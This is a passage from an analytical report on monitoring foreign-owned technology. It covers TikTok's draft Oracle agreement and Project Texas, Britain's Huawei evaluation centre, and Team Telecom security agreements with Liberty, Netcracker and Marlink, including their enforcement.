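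Newman extended the point to the recommendation engine. In a crisis abroad, videos critical of American policy might spread because Americans liked them, because TikTok's staff thought them newsworthy, or because Beijing had asked for them, and the results would look much the same from outside.

Simkins answered that ByteDance could not have heated a video in the United States by itself. Each promotion campaign has an identification number, and the subsidiary would have had to approve the campaign before American users saw its videos. Oracle and the third-party monitor would have compared the records with TikTok's written policies, and the agencies could have ordered an audit. He said ByteDance also could not have steered the recommendation engine by feeding it selected data, because Oracle and the subsidiary would have controlled the data on American users' behavior. The draft required all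 training of the American engine to take place in Oracle's cloud.

Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and another of TikTok's experts, argued that heating was normal in the industry because other social media companies also promote posts. The government had relied on a *Forbes* article about employees who misused the feature. Weber pointed out that the article described staff boosting their own accounts and those of people they knew, and did not link the abuse to China. According to TikTok, promotion accounts for less than 1 percent of video views in the United States.

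Weber's evidence weakens the claim that China had already used heating against Americans, but it doesn't answer Newman's narrower point, which Simkins came close to conceding. His defense relied mostly on approvals, records and audits of what employees did, and only a little on reading source code. He said the review of the recommendation engine was meant to stop anyone from secretly manipulating the engine after Oracle and the subsidiary had installed it, and not necessarily to examine how it made its choices.

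An auditor could have used the approvals and records to catch an employee who boosted a video without permission. They would have been much less useful if the employee had permission and a plausible business reason. An auditor can check whether a video about a foreign war met a policy of promoting timely, high-quality content, but many videos would meet that policy, so the check would not show why someone chose that one.

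The draft made this kind of influence harder to prove. Oracle had to test whether the recommendation engine worked as its documentation described. If it did not, the subsidiary's security committee and the monitor could make an "adverse finding", and ByteDance would have to correct the software. But they could not base a finding solely on "outcome-based evidence", meaning the videos people saw. The draft's stated reason was that a machine-learning system working as intended can still produce varied results. This is true, and the rule protected ByteDance from accusations based on a few odd examples. It also meant that a persistent tilt in what Americans saw could not establish a violation without other supporting evidence.

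### Britain's experience with Huawei

The longest real test of this kind of inspection took place in Britain, where phone companies had bought large amounts of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) has examined that equipment and its software since 2010. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes it as a facility in Banbury, Oxfordshire, that belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei pays for the centre, and the oversight board, led by British security officials, supervises its work and reports to the government's National Security Adviser.

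Huawei owned the center that inspected it, which gave it more influence over its inspector than ByteDance would have had over Oracle. The British government tried to compensate with outside checks. In 2020, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the center's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, found that the evaluators' abilities had improved over the previous year.

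The board said it could still offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment, because it kept finding problems in the way Huawei developed software. Converge Digest, a trade publication, reports that the evaluators had found a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. The board had also seen nothing to make it confident that Huawei could complete its own improvement plan. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* reports that a year later the board credited Huawei with "considerable progress" in some areas but found "no overall improvement" over three years in the quality of its software engineering and security.

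The evaluators were competent and, as far as the auditors could tell, independent, but the code was still not safe enough. An inspector can find and report flaws, but only the manufacturer can change the habits that produce them. Poor engineering also makes sabotage harder to recognize, because a deliberate flaw does not look suspicious among many accidental ones. An attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it whether or not it was deliberate.

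The British evaluators faced another difficulty that bears directly on Article IX. For years they could not confirm that the source code they had read in Banbury was the code running on British networks. In principle, they could check by compiling the source code themselves and comparing the result with the software Huawei had shipped. An exact match would show that they had read the right code. But Huawei's build process was so complicated that compiling the same files did not reliably give the same result, so a mismatch did not prove that Huawei had shipped something different. Without a reliable way to check, the phone companies learned less from a clean review than they needed to know about the equipment they had installed.

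The TikTok draft avoided most of this problem by having Oracle and the subsidiary build the American software from the files in the transparency center, so there would have been no separate ByteDance version to compare it with. This is probably the best feature of Article IX, but it would be hard to copy where the inspected party insists on building and installing its own software, as equipment makers usually do.

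Outsiders can no longer follow the British test. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* cites a newspaper report that Nadine Dorries, then the minister responsible, decided in 2021 to stop publishing the board's findings. The earlier reports were useful partly because they were embarrassing. Phone companies could read them before buying more equipment, and Huawei had a public record to improve on.

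### How AI changes the time estimate

Newman's figures date from negotiations in 2022 and a declaration in 2024. AI models now analyze code far better than they did then, and a company can run thousands of copies at once, so Oracle's three-year figure is no longer a good guide to how long an initial review of TikTok's code would take.

AI models process text in small pieces called tokens. If a line of code averages ten tokens, TikTok's 2 billion lines come to 20 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a model could read all of the code once for about $100,000. A full inspection would cost more, because finding some flaws requires the model to process several distant parts of the code together, which takes more than one reading, and because the model's own analysis costs extra. But even a hundred times the cost of one reading would be $10 million, and TikTok says it spent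 more than $2 billion on Project Texas. Neither money nor reading speed would now prevent Oracle from covering the code in 180 days.

Finishing the inspection takes more work than reading the code. If the AI raised one false alarm for every 10,000 lines, there would be 200,000 false alarms. Dismissing them at an hour each would occupy about 200 engineers full time for six months. Better models can sort many of the alarms themselves, so engineers might have far fewer to check, but someone has to decide how far to trust the sorting. ByteDance would then have to repair the real flaws, and Oracle would have to inspect the repairs. The Huawei reports suggest that this stage can take years if the manufacturer's engineering is poor.

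AI also helps people write code faster. If ByteDance's engineers used it to produce several times as many updates, Oracle would have more to inspect and would find it harder to meet the 30-day limit for server code. Oracle would probably keep up by using more AI, so the agencies would be relying somewhat less on its engineers and more on the model they use. The agencies would then need to know who made that model, how well it finds deliberately hidden code as opposed to ordinary mistakes, and whether ByteDance could test its code against the same model before submitting it.

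Newman's argument about heating is the least affected. An AI model could search millions of promotion records for patterns that a human auditor would miss, which would be a real improvement on spot checks. But it would rely on what employees did and what viewers saw, and under the draft a pattern in what viewers saw could not establish a violation by itself.

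## How the monitor controls data flows

Social media apps work by sending information, so even an app with nothing hidden in its code can send a great deal of it abroad. Under the 2022 draft agreement, Oracle therefore had to control data flows as well as inspect code. It had to let some of Americans' data leave for ByteDance and for users in other countries, keep the rest in the United States, and help prove to the monitoring agencies that the rest had stayed. Proving this was harder, because a log with no recorded transfers shows that no data left only if the log covers every route by which data could leave.

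### Three tiers of data

The draft sorted American users' data into three tiers. The U.S. Court of Appeals in Washington (2024) later noted that neither side disputed the plan's broad outline.

*Protected Data*, the default tier, covered anything TikTok collected from an American user, including passwords, private messages, contact lists, viewing history, location and typing rhythm. TikTok's companies had to keep it in the United States, inside Oracle's cloud, and, within 18 months, delete records of what each person watched or liked. Only employees of Oracle and TikTok US Data Security who needed the data for their jobs would normally have had credentials to access it. Although the data had to stay in the United States, TikTok US Data Security's staff in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could view it remotely.

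*Excepted Data* could go to ByteDance even though it came from American users. This tier included engineering and business statistics, data needed to connect the American service to the rest of TikTok, some shopping records, and data that professional creators chose to share to promote themselves. It also included hashes of usernames, phone numbers and email addresses. A hash is a string of characters that a formula computes from the original, and TikTok would have used these hashes only to recognize American users and direct those users to the American servers. Three annexes listed the exact fields for the statistics, connection data and shopping records, but their contents remain under seal, so outsiders cannot judge the original list. The companies could add to the tier only with the agencies' written consent.

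*Public Data* was anything that any TikTok user could see, such as public videos and comments, and it could be sent anywhere. ByteDance could also receive it in bulk, faster than an ordinary user could collect it. If the agencies wanted to move a public field back into the protected tier, the subsidiary's security committee could refuse by confirming that the field was consistent with its privacy program and with the normal practice of companies such as YouTube and Facebook.

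The tiers covered only people whom the draft counted as American users. TikTok would have classified users at registration, first by the country code of the phone's SIM card and then by other signs, such as the IP address. An American who signed up in Paris with a French SIM card would have fallen outside the tiers unless she asked TikTok to reclassify her.

Article XI would also have let some employees of ByteDance and TikTok Inc. see Protected Data for legal and compliance matters and for emergencies involving health, safety or security. They would have followed a *Limited Access Protocol*, which the companies would write with Oracle. It had to specify when access was allowed, which staff could have it and which data fields they could see. Those staff would have worked in an environment that Oracle built and could audit. The protocol would have taken effect unless the agencies objected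 within 30 days. It could also have overridden Article XI's general ban on transferring Protected Data to people and companies in China and certain other countries.

### The controls on each way out

The draft had a control for each way data could leave the American service: from its central servers, from delivery servers closer to viewers, or directly from the phone.

The subsidiary would have run the central servers inside Oracle's cloud, where Oracle could refuse a login. Excepted Data had to leave through *gateways* (monitored connection points), and the subsidiary first had to check that it contained only the fields and formats in the annexes. Oracle had to monitor all data exchanged between the American service and ByteDance's systems for other countries, or any other computer on the internet. It could block whatever it considered unexpected or unauthorized, and it had one day to report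 a confirmed exchange that could have given someone improper access. Encrypted traffic is unreadable without the key, so the companies had to ensure that encryption did not interfere with Oracle's monitoring.

Gateway logs are weak evidence if data can bypass the gateway, so the monitor or the agencies could also ask the subsidiary for staff interviews and a review of the system's architecture to confirm that Excepted Data had no other route out. The architecture review came closest to proving that nothing else had left, but it would have gone out of date whenever engineers changed the system.

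To make videos load quickly, companies copy them to a *content delivery network*, a set of servers spread out near viewers. Section 8.5 allowed TikTok to keep these servers outside Oracle's cloud. If a commercial provider ran them, the servers delivering videos in the United States had to be located there. Oracle also had to be alerted if anyone changed the setting that determines where a server fetches its content, because a malicious change could connect the server to a computer that Oracle did not control. If the subsidiary ran its own delivery servers, Oracle had to review their code, and the servers could handle no Protected Data except internet addresses, which they had to mask in storage. ByteDance was not allowed to access either kind of server.

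Data sent from the phone was probably the hardest to control, since an app can contact any server without going through Oracle's cloud. Section 9.8 called for *interceptors* inside the app, software that would check its data flows against a set of rules and block those that broke them. They would also have logged the app's behavior and alerted Oracle to problems. Because interceptors would check what the app actually sent, they could have caught a leak that Oracle's code inspectors had missed. The subsidiary had to submit the design within 60 days of the date when TikTok had to be running on Oracle's servers, and put the protections into effect within 120 days of that date. Within another week, ByteDance had to make every American user install the new version.

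None of these controls could affect copies that ByteDance already held. ByteDance had to transfer its older data to Oracle and destroy its own copies within 120 days of confirming the transfer. An auditor would then have checked the companies' American systems, and an outside firm paid by ByteDance would have helped verify the deletion worldwide. But an auditor can still miss a copy on a server that a company has not disclosed.

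### A view, a comment and a purchase

Suppose an American user watches a cooking video, posts a public comment under it and buys the pan through the app. Under the draft, her three actions would have produced records in all three tiers.

| Record | Tier | Who could see it | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which video she watched, and for how long | Protected | Oracle and subsidiary staff who needed it | Oracle's American cloud, for up to 18 months |
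| The video's total number of views | Public | Anyone, including ByteDance | Anywhere |
| Her comment and the username beside it | Public | Anyone, including ByteDance | Anywhere |
| Her location and device when she posted | Protected | Oracle and subsidiary staff who needed it | Oracle's American cloud |
| Her order, in the fields listed in the shopping annex | Excepted | The subsidiary, ByteDance, its affiliates and others involved in the sale | Abroad for a year, then back to the subsidiary alone unless an authorized shopping function still needed it |
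| Her purchase history | Protected | Oracle and subsidiary staff who needed it | Oracle's American cloud |

ByteDance staff could have seen the Protected records only under the Limited Access Protocol or with the agencies' written consent.

The comment would have revealed part of a protected record, because anyone who read it could guess that she had watched the video. The purchase is the least clear of the three actions. The draft listed purchase history as Protected, but data from the same sale counted as Excepted Data if it was necessary for the sale and TikTok had told her that it might go abroad. A seller in China would need her name and home address to ship her the pan, but the annex is sealed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the permitted fields included them.

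### Why a global service weakens the boundary

A boundary is easy to police if all outgoing data is a violation, but TikTok had to let some data out to work. TikTok's 2023 information sheet, *Protecting U.S. National Security Interests*, gives two examples: a message from an American to someone abroad, and a video that an American wants to share with the world. Perault (2024), in *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?*, adds that when an American deletes a video, TikTok has to send data abroad to remove it there too. TikTok said that CFIUS had accepted these kinds of transfer during the negotiations.

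Once some data is allowed to leave, Oracle has to judge what each transfer contains. Fixed formats make this easier, since a field meant for a view count has little room for a private message. Videos are harder to check because they are large files, and someone could hide other data inside them. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals, Americans uploaded more than 5.5 billion videos to TikTok in a single year. If someone hid only 100 bytes in each, the total would be 550 gigabytes, or about 3 kilobytes for each of TikTok's 170 million American users, enough for a name, an address and a short profile. ByteDance would have needed hidden code on the American servers to do this. Oracle's inspectors might have found that code, but the gateway logs alone would have shown only ordinary videos going abroad.

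The exceptions for people were harder to define than those for data. Pirate Wires, an online publication, asked whether Oracle would object if an employee of the subsidiary cited business needs or an emergency to share data with ByteDance's audit or payments teams. TikTok replied that only vetted employees of the subsidiary would have access to the data in Oracle's cloud, and Oracle did not comment. The publication relied on ByteDance's job advertisements, which showed that staff worked across several products but not that they would receive Protected Data. The draft partly addressed the question by limiting the purposes and requiring an environment that Oracle could audit, but it left the details to a protocol that the companies had not yet submitted. Even with a good protocol, an audit log would show which records an employee had opened but not what he later did with the information.

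### Whether anonymized data is safe

A company anonymizes data by removing or disguising whatever identifies a person, and aggregates it by combining many people's records into totals. Under the draft, Protected Data stayed protected "even if de-identified, anonymized, or aggregated". Yet the draft also relied on these methods when it allowed the engineering and business statistics to go to ByteDance as Excepted Data. According to TikTok's list of terms for the annexes, dated August 19, 2022, this data "will be aggregated and will not contain identifiable information".

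Totals for millions of people reveal almost nothing about any one of them, but totals for small groups can reveal more. The terms include city, predicted age group, predicted gender and device model. If a report counted users by all four at once, some groups in a small town would contain only one person, and the report would describe that person. The terms also include "coarse location", defined as less precise than coordinates with three decimal places. Two decimal places still narrow a position to roughly a kilometer, an area that may hold thousands of people in a city but only one household in the countryside. A minimum group size would remove much of this risk. The published list of terms does not set one, though the sealed annexes may.

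Hashes have a similar weakness. Nobody can run the formula backward to recover a phone number, but there are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers. A computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second could try them all in about 17 minutes and find the match. Mixing a secret key into each hash would prevent this if ByteDance did not have the key, but the draft's definition does not mention one. The draft allowed ByteDance to use the hashes only for routing users, and relied on ByteDance to obey that limit.

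The government also objected that TikTok could use contact lists to collect details of people who had never used the app. TikTok answered that users had to opt in, and that it anonymized the contacts and used them only to help people find each other. But to match one user's contact with another user's account, the system has to recognize the same person in both places, so an anonymized contact still works as an identifier. The court did not settle the technical question, because it held that the government's case did not depend on such details. TikTok's methods would have made casual misuse harder, but they offered much less protection against a state that could compare the data with records it already held.

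### Project Texas in operation

According to TikTok's timeline, the company began Project Texas, its partial version of this system, in March 2021. By July 2022 it was routing all new American traffic to Oracle and storing it only there. In October 2022 it cut off everyone outside the subsidiary from TikTok's environment in Oracle's cloud.

Perault's assessment for *Lawfare*, a legal and national security publication, describes TikTok's progress by May 2024. It relies entirely on what TikTok's representatives said at a briefing, and TikTok helped fund the university center that Perault directed. They said the subsidiary had grown from about 700 employees in January 2023 to more than 2,000. Every American user was on a version of TikTok that ran in Oracle's environment, and Oracle was monitoring the data entering and leaving that environment and could shut off the entire flow.

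By TikTok's own account, two of the data controls were unfinished. Oracle's extra layer of security around the phone app was not ready, and TikTok had not finished deleting older American data from foreign servers, so the auditor it had hired could not yet confirm the deletion. There was no third-party monitor because there was no agreement for one to enforce. The government had also not agreed to receive Oracle's reports of risks, so Oracle had no agreed procedure for telling officials if it found an improper transfer.

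In the monitor's absence, journalists and former employees did some of its work. On January 30, 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* published employees' claims that TikTok's American operation was still sharing some users' identifiable information with ByteDance, according to IAPP's *TikTok employees claim company still shares Americans' data* (2024). Managers sometimes told workers to share data with ByteDance colleagues, according to the newspaper's report as quoted by Social Media Today. Staff bypassed the official Project Texas channels to do so, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chinese parent company still accessing US TikTok user data and tweaking algorithm*.

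The most specific account comes from Evan Turner, a data scientist who worked at TikTok from April to September 2022. *Some ex-TikTok employees say the social media service worked closely* (Sternlicht, 2024) reports that Turner emailed spreadsheets to ByteDance workers in Beijing about every two weeks. The spreadsheets covered hundreds of thousands of American users and included their names, email addresses and internet addresses. His account shows how a routine business task could send protected information to China after Project Texas had begun. Turner left before October 2022, when TikTok says it closed off the Oracle environment, so his account is not evidence that the later boundary leaked.

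Experts disagreed about how serious this was. Anton Dahbura of Johns Hopkins University called the transfers "very concerning" because even a small spreadsheet could be very damaging to certain people. Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech attributed them to a large company's growing pains. One former manager told Sternlicht that Project Texas had made a "significant difference". TikTok dismissed the allegations as the work of "disgruntled ex-employees" and, according to Information Age, published a long rebuttal on X. Of the 11 former employees Sternlicht interviewed, the company had fired four, and four had filed complaints with government agencies. Their grievances are a reason for caution, but not enough to dismiss a detailed account like Turner's.

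Other former employees described a leak through Lark, the office messaging system that TikTok shared with ByteDance. Patrick Spaulding Ryan, who led TikTok's security compliance until June 2022, told Fortune (2024) that staff routinely shared American users' data for testing and troubleshooting on internal systems that ByteDance controlled. *Here's more details about the access ByteDance had* (Mathews, 2024) reports that the team responsible for isolating the data often moved it out through Lark. It also notes that there was no evidence that the Chinese government used this access to spy on Americans. TikTok called the reporting inaccurate.

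TikTok's statements about Lark were inconsistent. In May 2023 a spokesperson said the company was still moving American data and would later host messages about it on a separate system. A later post on X said the secure environment had been complete since January 2023. When *Fortune* asked about the difference, TikTok said the infrastructure had been ready in January 2023 but that the company was still isolating the data inside it. An internal memo from December 2023, which Sternlicht also mentions, promised Project Texas staff new devices and communication tools after they had raised concerns about using ByteDance's. The memo is stronger evidence than most of the interviews because it came from the company and described a problem that still existed about a year after the supposed completion date.

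Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 the Justice Department cited the Lark transfers as one reason it considered Project Texas insufficient. Oracle's gateways could not have stopped an employee with legitimate access from copying a record into a chat window on ByteDance's system. Article XII of the draft addressed this by requiring the subsidiary to use separate communications systems that ByteDance could not access, and a third-party monitor could have checked whether staff used them. TikTok was hosting its app with Oracle before it had finished separating the tools its employees used every day.

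The court also cited an allegation from former employees that the ByteDance subsidiary running TikTok in the United States had itself "approved sending U.S. data to China several times". CPO Magazine describes a whistleblower who believed that TikTok could keep data within national borders, but only by going further than Project Texas. TikTok said the whistleblower had misunderstood the code. If the subsidiary did approve the transfers, neither separate tools nor better code would have prevented them. The draft would have required the agencies' consent for most such transfers, but Project Texas left the decision to a company that ByteDance owned.

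## How telecom agreements govern facilities, staff and networks

TikTok's plan would have put the app on servers run by Oracle, an American company that could refuse any login. A phone network cannot be isolated as completely, because its equipment sits in many buildings and many employees and contractors need access to keep it running. Some of them could copy call records, route traffic through another country or shut down part of the service. Team Telecom, which advises the FCC on foreign-owned carriers, therefore concentrates on who can get into the network, where they work and what equipment the company installs, and it gets most of this information from the company.

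### Letters and formal agreements

Team Telecom records a carrier's promises in one of two documents. A *letter of agreement*, also called a letter of assurances, is a signed letter from the company to the agencies that lists its commitments. A *network security agreement* is a more formal contract that the government also signs. The difference has little legal effect once the FCC has made the promises a condition of the license.

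Formal agreements have generally been longer than letters, but some later letters are about as long. The letter that China Telecom's American subsidiary signed in 2007 had five provisions. The letter Liberty Latin America (2020) sent to the Justice and Defense Departments on July 1, 2020, fills 11 pages and has nearly 50 numbered paragraphs. Liberty, a Bermuda company, was buying AT&T's mobile business in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, and its promises applied only to that purchase.

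### What Liberty promised

Liberty had to appoint a security officer whom the two departments could reject. The officer had to live in the United States, hold only American citizenship, and be eligible for a Secret clearance. Officials could call the officer at any hour and demand an in-person meeting within 72 hours. Liberty could not leave the post vacant for more than 60 days.

A second employee, whom the FBI had to approve, would handle warrants and wiretap orders. This person had access to all of Liberty's American customer records and normally had five days to answer an order. Liberty also had to give officials diagrams of its surveillance capabilities, and it could not tell a foreign government that it had received an order. The letter was therefore meant both to keep foreign governments out of the network and to preserve American investigators' access to it.

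The rules on foreign staff were among the strictest. Liberty had to give 30 days' notice, with personal details, before any foreign employee, contractor or supplier got access to customer records, communications or the network. Viewing data remotely counted as access, so a support worker in Bermuda who could open a customer's bill needed vetting, as did an engineer entering a switching station in San Juan.

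Liberty had to list its network equipment within 30 days of the FCC's approval, including the maker, model and version of every item and the contractors who installed or maintained it. Officials could check the list for manufacturers they distrusted. Liberty then had to give 30 days' notice before adding or modifying any equipment. The letter defined equipment to include software and operating systems and made no exception for emergencies, so under a literal reading Liberty would have had to wait up to 30 days to install an urgent security patch. Officials may have read the clause less strictly.

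Engineers manage a phone network from *network operations centers*, control rooms where they watch traffic, fix faults and change how the network runs. Officials worry about who controls these centers because that control brings much of the power over the network, wherever the cables and antennas are. Liberty had to give 60 days' notice before moving a center, and 30 days' notice before storing customer records in a new place or hiring a new contractor for sensitive work. Twice a year, it also had to list the other carriers it exchanged traffic with.

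As in the TikTok draft, silence from officials counted as approval for new equipment, new contractors and a relocated operations center. The letter had no such rule for foreign staff, and another paragraph refers to foreign people the departments had "approved", which suggests that Liberty had to wait for an answer before giving them access.

So that officials could check its compliance, Liberty had to send them an annual report that included a list of everyone with access to American customer records. It also had to notify them of security incidents within 72 hours and let them visit sites and interview staff on a day's notice. Liberty certified the statements in its letter under the federal law against false statements, so lying in it would have been a crime. If officials later found the terms inadequate, Liberty had to resolve their concerns, or they could ask the FCC to revoke its licenses.

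The letter did not require an outside auditor. Officials could have checked Liberty's reports by visiting, but if they were too busy, they had to rely on the reports alone.

### Netcracker's auditor, logs and customers

The Justice Department has published the outline of a stricter arrangement with Netcracker Technology Corporation, a software supplier rather than a carrier. Phone companies use Netcracker's software to run their networks and bill their customers, so its engineers sometimes need to work inside those networks. Netcracker accepted the arrangement in 2017 to end a criminal investigation, not as a condition of an FCC license. Officials worried, as they do with foreign-owned carriers, that someone abroad might use legitimate access to steal data or interfere with an American network.

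The Department of Justice's *Enhanced Security Plan for U.S.-Based Customers' Domestic Communications Infrastructure* requires a security director with a Top Secret clearance and expertise in assessing the security of computer code. Justice Department officials must approve the appointment. The director must also be a corporate officer with enough authority and resources to make the company comply. Liberty's letter specified similar authority but a lower clearance, and it did not require expertise in code.

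Netcracker must also hire a third-party auditor to check compliance with the whole plan every year, and must make the auditor available to the security director and the officials. The published outline does not specify who can veto or dismiss the auditor. Rules on veto and dismissal were the monitor's main protection in the TikTok draft.

The auditor depends on Netcracker's logs, which must record staff access to sensitive data, and staff activity on any system that can reach that data, in enough detail for the director or the auditor to detect unauthorized activity. If an engineer logged in to a billing system to correct one invoice and also downloaded 50,000 customer records, a log of activity would show the download, but a log of logins alone would not. The plan does not list the fields that the logs must contain, so Netcracker cannot comply merely by recording a fixed set of fields, even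 if they are useless to an auditor. The drawback is that the company may learn its logs had too little detail only after an auditor has needed them.

The security policy must also include alerts for attempted break-ins and controls that can detect unusual behavior by users. Without alerts, an annual auditor might not discover a theft until eleven months after it happened.

Sensitive data must generally stay in the United States, but the plan makes an exception for billing and customer orders. Under the security director's supervision, Netcracker's staff abroad may use a *remote desktop*, which sends them only pictures of the screen and sends back only their keystrokes and mouse movements. An engineer can then fix a customer's order without receiving the underlying file. The engineer could still photograph the screen, so the method prevents bulk copying much better than the copying of a few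 names. For other transfers abroad, Netcracker must generally anonymize the data and get the American customer's written consent.

The plan also moves many of Netcracker's own systems to the United States, including its servers for files, customer support requests, software builds, encryption keys and audit logs. Keeping the logs there is sensible, because an intruder who can edit them can erase the evidence. Netcracker must track every change to its source code. At set intervals, it must also give officials, or an outside firm they choose, the code of each major release that its American customers use. Unlike Oracle's engineers under the TikTok draft, these reviewers do not have to approve an update before it goes out.

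In the most unusual part of the plan, Netcracker's customers must be able to inspect everything the company transfers through its connection to their networks, "without assistance from or notification to" Netcracker. If Netcracker encrypts a transfer with its own system, it must hand over the keys before sending the data. Netcracker would not know when a phone company was reading its traffic, whereas ByteDance could have watched Oracle's inspectors at work in its transparency center.

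Customers make good inspectors in some ways. They know what traffic on their networks should look like, they don't depend on Netcracker for fees, and a leak would harm them directly. But a phone company may also want cheap, fast support. Netcracker needs a customer's written consent to enter its network from outside the customer's premises, and a customer who trusts its supplier may sign without much thought for national security. The right to inspect is also little use to a small carrier that has nobody to carry out inspections.

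| Subject | Liberty's letter | Netcracker's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person in the company | Security officer eligible for a Secret clearance | Security director with a Top Secret clearance |
| Outside auditor | None | Annual audit |
| Logs | The company's security plan must cover how it keeps them | Detailed enough to detect unauthorized activity |
| Access from abroad | 30 days' notice for each foreign person; officials may object | Limits in the plan, plus the customer's written consent |
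| Inspection by customers | None | Customers can read all transfers without telling Netcracker |
| Visits by officials | Any site, on 24 hours' notice | All infrastructure worldwide that serves American customers |

### Two visits in a decade

*Threats to U.S. Networks*, a June 2020 staff report from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how officials had overseen carriers owned by the Chinese state. Team Telecom had made a security agreement with China Telecom Americas in 2007 and another with Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet in 2009. In more than ten years, it had made two site visits each to China Telecom Americas and ComNet, or roughly one visit to each company every six years. A third carrier, China Unicom Americas, had no security agreement, so Team Telecom had no commitments to check.

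The government had the right to ask questions but made little use of it. For most of this period Team Telecom was an informal group, and no law set out its duties or required it to inspect anyone. A letter with five provisions also gave officials little to inspect. But better terms alone would not have solved the problem. Liberty's letter lets officials visit on a day's notice, but they still need the staff and time to do so.

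In April 2020, two months before the Senate report, the Justice Department and other agencies recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom Americas' authorizations. They said, among other things, that the company had given the government inaccurate information about where it stored its American records. The FCC revoked the authorizations in October 2021, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022. The FCC also revoked the authorizations of Pacific Networks and ComNet in March 2022.

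Officials identified the breach in the China Telecom case. The company had not reported it, and no outside auditor was involved. The FCC found that China Telecom Americas had broken two of the five provisions in its 2007 letter, but it revoked the company's authorization mainly because the Chinese government owned the company and could exploit it. By 2020 officials doubted that any agreement could contain that risk, because the agreement depended on the company's honesty. The case is weak evidence that monitoring detects violations, because officials closely examined the company's conduct when they were already deciding whether it should operate in the country.

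Revocation did not remove Chinese carriers from American networks completely. Companies can provide some services, such as certain data and hosting services, without the type of authorization that the FCC had revoked. *Stranger Pings*, a later report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, covers Chinese telecom companies still operating in the United States. In announcing the report, the committee called for cutting the companies' subsidiaries out of domestic infrastructure. Revoking a company's authorization ends the government's best means of enforcing the company's promises about its remaining business.

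### Liberty's late report

Liberty's case shows how even a clear deadline can fail when companies disagree about who is responsible. In January 2023, hackers stole data from a supplier that had worked for AT&T. AT&T had given the supplier information about its mobile customers years before selling some of those customers to Liberty. The stolen data covered 130,690 accounts and 269,114 phone lines that had since become Liberty's, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Liberty Latin America Limited* (2024), which refers to AT&T only as "Carrier 1".

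The seller told Liberty about the theft on January 14 and sent more information around January 19. Under its letter, Liberty had 72 hours to tell the Justice Department about unauthorized access to any information relating to its customers. It told the department on about March 31, roughly ten weeks after it had the information. National Law Review's *Data Security Is National Security* (2024) notes that the 72-hour deadline was much shorter than the FCC's ordinary one at the time, which gave carriers seven business days after reasonably determining that a breach had occurred.

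Liberty had spent much of that time arguing with the seller about who should report. It had some grounds for confusion. It had never dealt with the supplier, hackers had not entered any of its systems, and it had not known that the supplier held the data. The information it received in January was also incomplete and contradictory. But the letter covered information "referring or relating in any way" to Liberty's customers, and a 72-hour deadline is meant to ensure a warning before the company has settled every detail.

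Liberty paid a $100,000 civil penalty and agreed to improve its training and its plan for handling incidents. The FCC learned of the violation from Liberty's own late breach report, not from a site visit or an audit. Even an excellent audit of Liberty's network would probably have missed the theft, because the stolen copy was on a computer Liberty did not know about. An auditor who read the company's correspondence in January could have noticed that the deadline had passed. The monitor in the TikTok draft would have had that kind of access routinely, but Liberty's letter did not provide for such a monitor.

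National Law Review also notes that carriers with letters face regular compliance audits. For Liberty, these could only have been government checks or ones the company arranged itself, because its letter required no others.

### Marlink's unvetted employees

The satellite company Marlink promised in 2022 to notify the Justice Department before giving foreign employees access, but it broke that promise. The FCC's *In the Matter of Marlink, Inc* (2026) found that 303 foreign employees could reach Marlink's American customer records or network, and that the company had not submitted 186 of them (61 percent) for vetting before giving them access. The FCC blamed Marlink's inadequate manual screening process.

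On May 22, 2024, two years after signing the letter, Marlink notified the department that it intended to give several foreign employees access to American records. Officials reviewing the request discovered the violation when they found that some foreign employees already had access without notice. They referred the case to the FCC on May 1, 2025, and FCC investigators then determined the full number of employees with unreported access.

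The government found the breach while following up a notice that Marlink had sent. If Marlink had sent nothing, officials would have had no request to investigate. This is a serious weakness in a system that depends on notices, because a dishonest company that sends none may be harder to catch than a careless one that sends some.

The missing check was also a simple comparison between the list of foreign employees who could log in and the list of those Marlink had submitted to the department. An auditor with both lists could have found the 186 names in a day or two, without reading source code or understanding satellite technology. Marlink's letter required an annual report, and if the report listed everyone with access to customer records, as Liberty's had to, officials could have made much of the comparison themselves. The public record does not show whether Marlink's reports contained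 such a list or whether anyone checked it.

The department later approved access for all 186 employees. Marlink's failure therefore seems to have been mostly administrative, and there is no sign that any of the employees was a spy. But officials did not know this during the months or years when the employees had access, and vetting them afterward would have been too late to stop a dangerous employee from copying records.

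Marlink settled on January 8, 2026, agreeing to pay $175,000, about $940 for each unvetted employee, and to adopt a compliance plan with a senior officer in charge. The plan requires a check of every new employee, a system to track notices to the department, written procedures and annual training. The compliance officer must send the FCC four reports over three years and certify under penalty of perjury whether the company knows of any violations and, if so, what they were.

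These measures would probably have prevented the original mistake, but the settlement does not require an outside auditor. Its "Compliance Audits" paragraph requires Marlink only to send the FCC a copy of the annual report it already writes for the Justice Department. The government again chose to rely mainly on the company's reports about itself, even though the company's own procedures had missed most of the people they were supposed to catch.

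### Whether Marlink was the first

The FCC (2026) announced the settlement as the "first ever" enforcement of a Team Telecom agreement. The law firm White & Case repeats this in *FCC announces first-ever Team Telecom enforcement*, but Mayer Brown treats the Liberty settlement, a year and a half earlier, as a similar enforcement action. The "first ever" claim is hard to reconcile with the FCC's own announcement of the Liberty settlement, which said that Team Telecom had reviewed Liberty's purchase and negotiated the letter (FCC, 2024). Loyaan Egal, who then led the FCC's enforcement bureau, was in a good position to know, because Liberty's letter had named him, while he was at the Justice Department, as one of the officials who would receive its annual reports.

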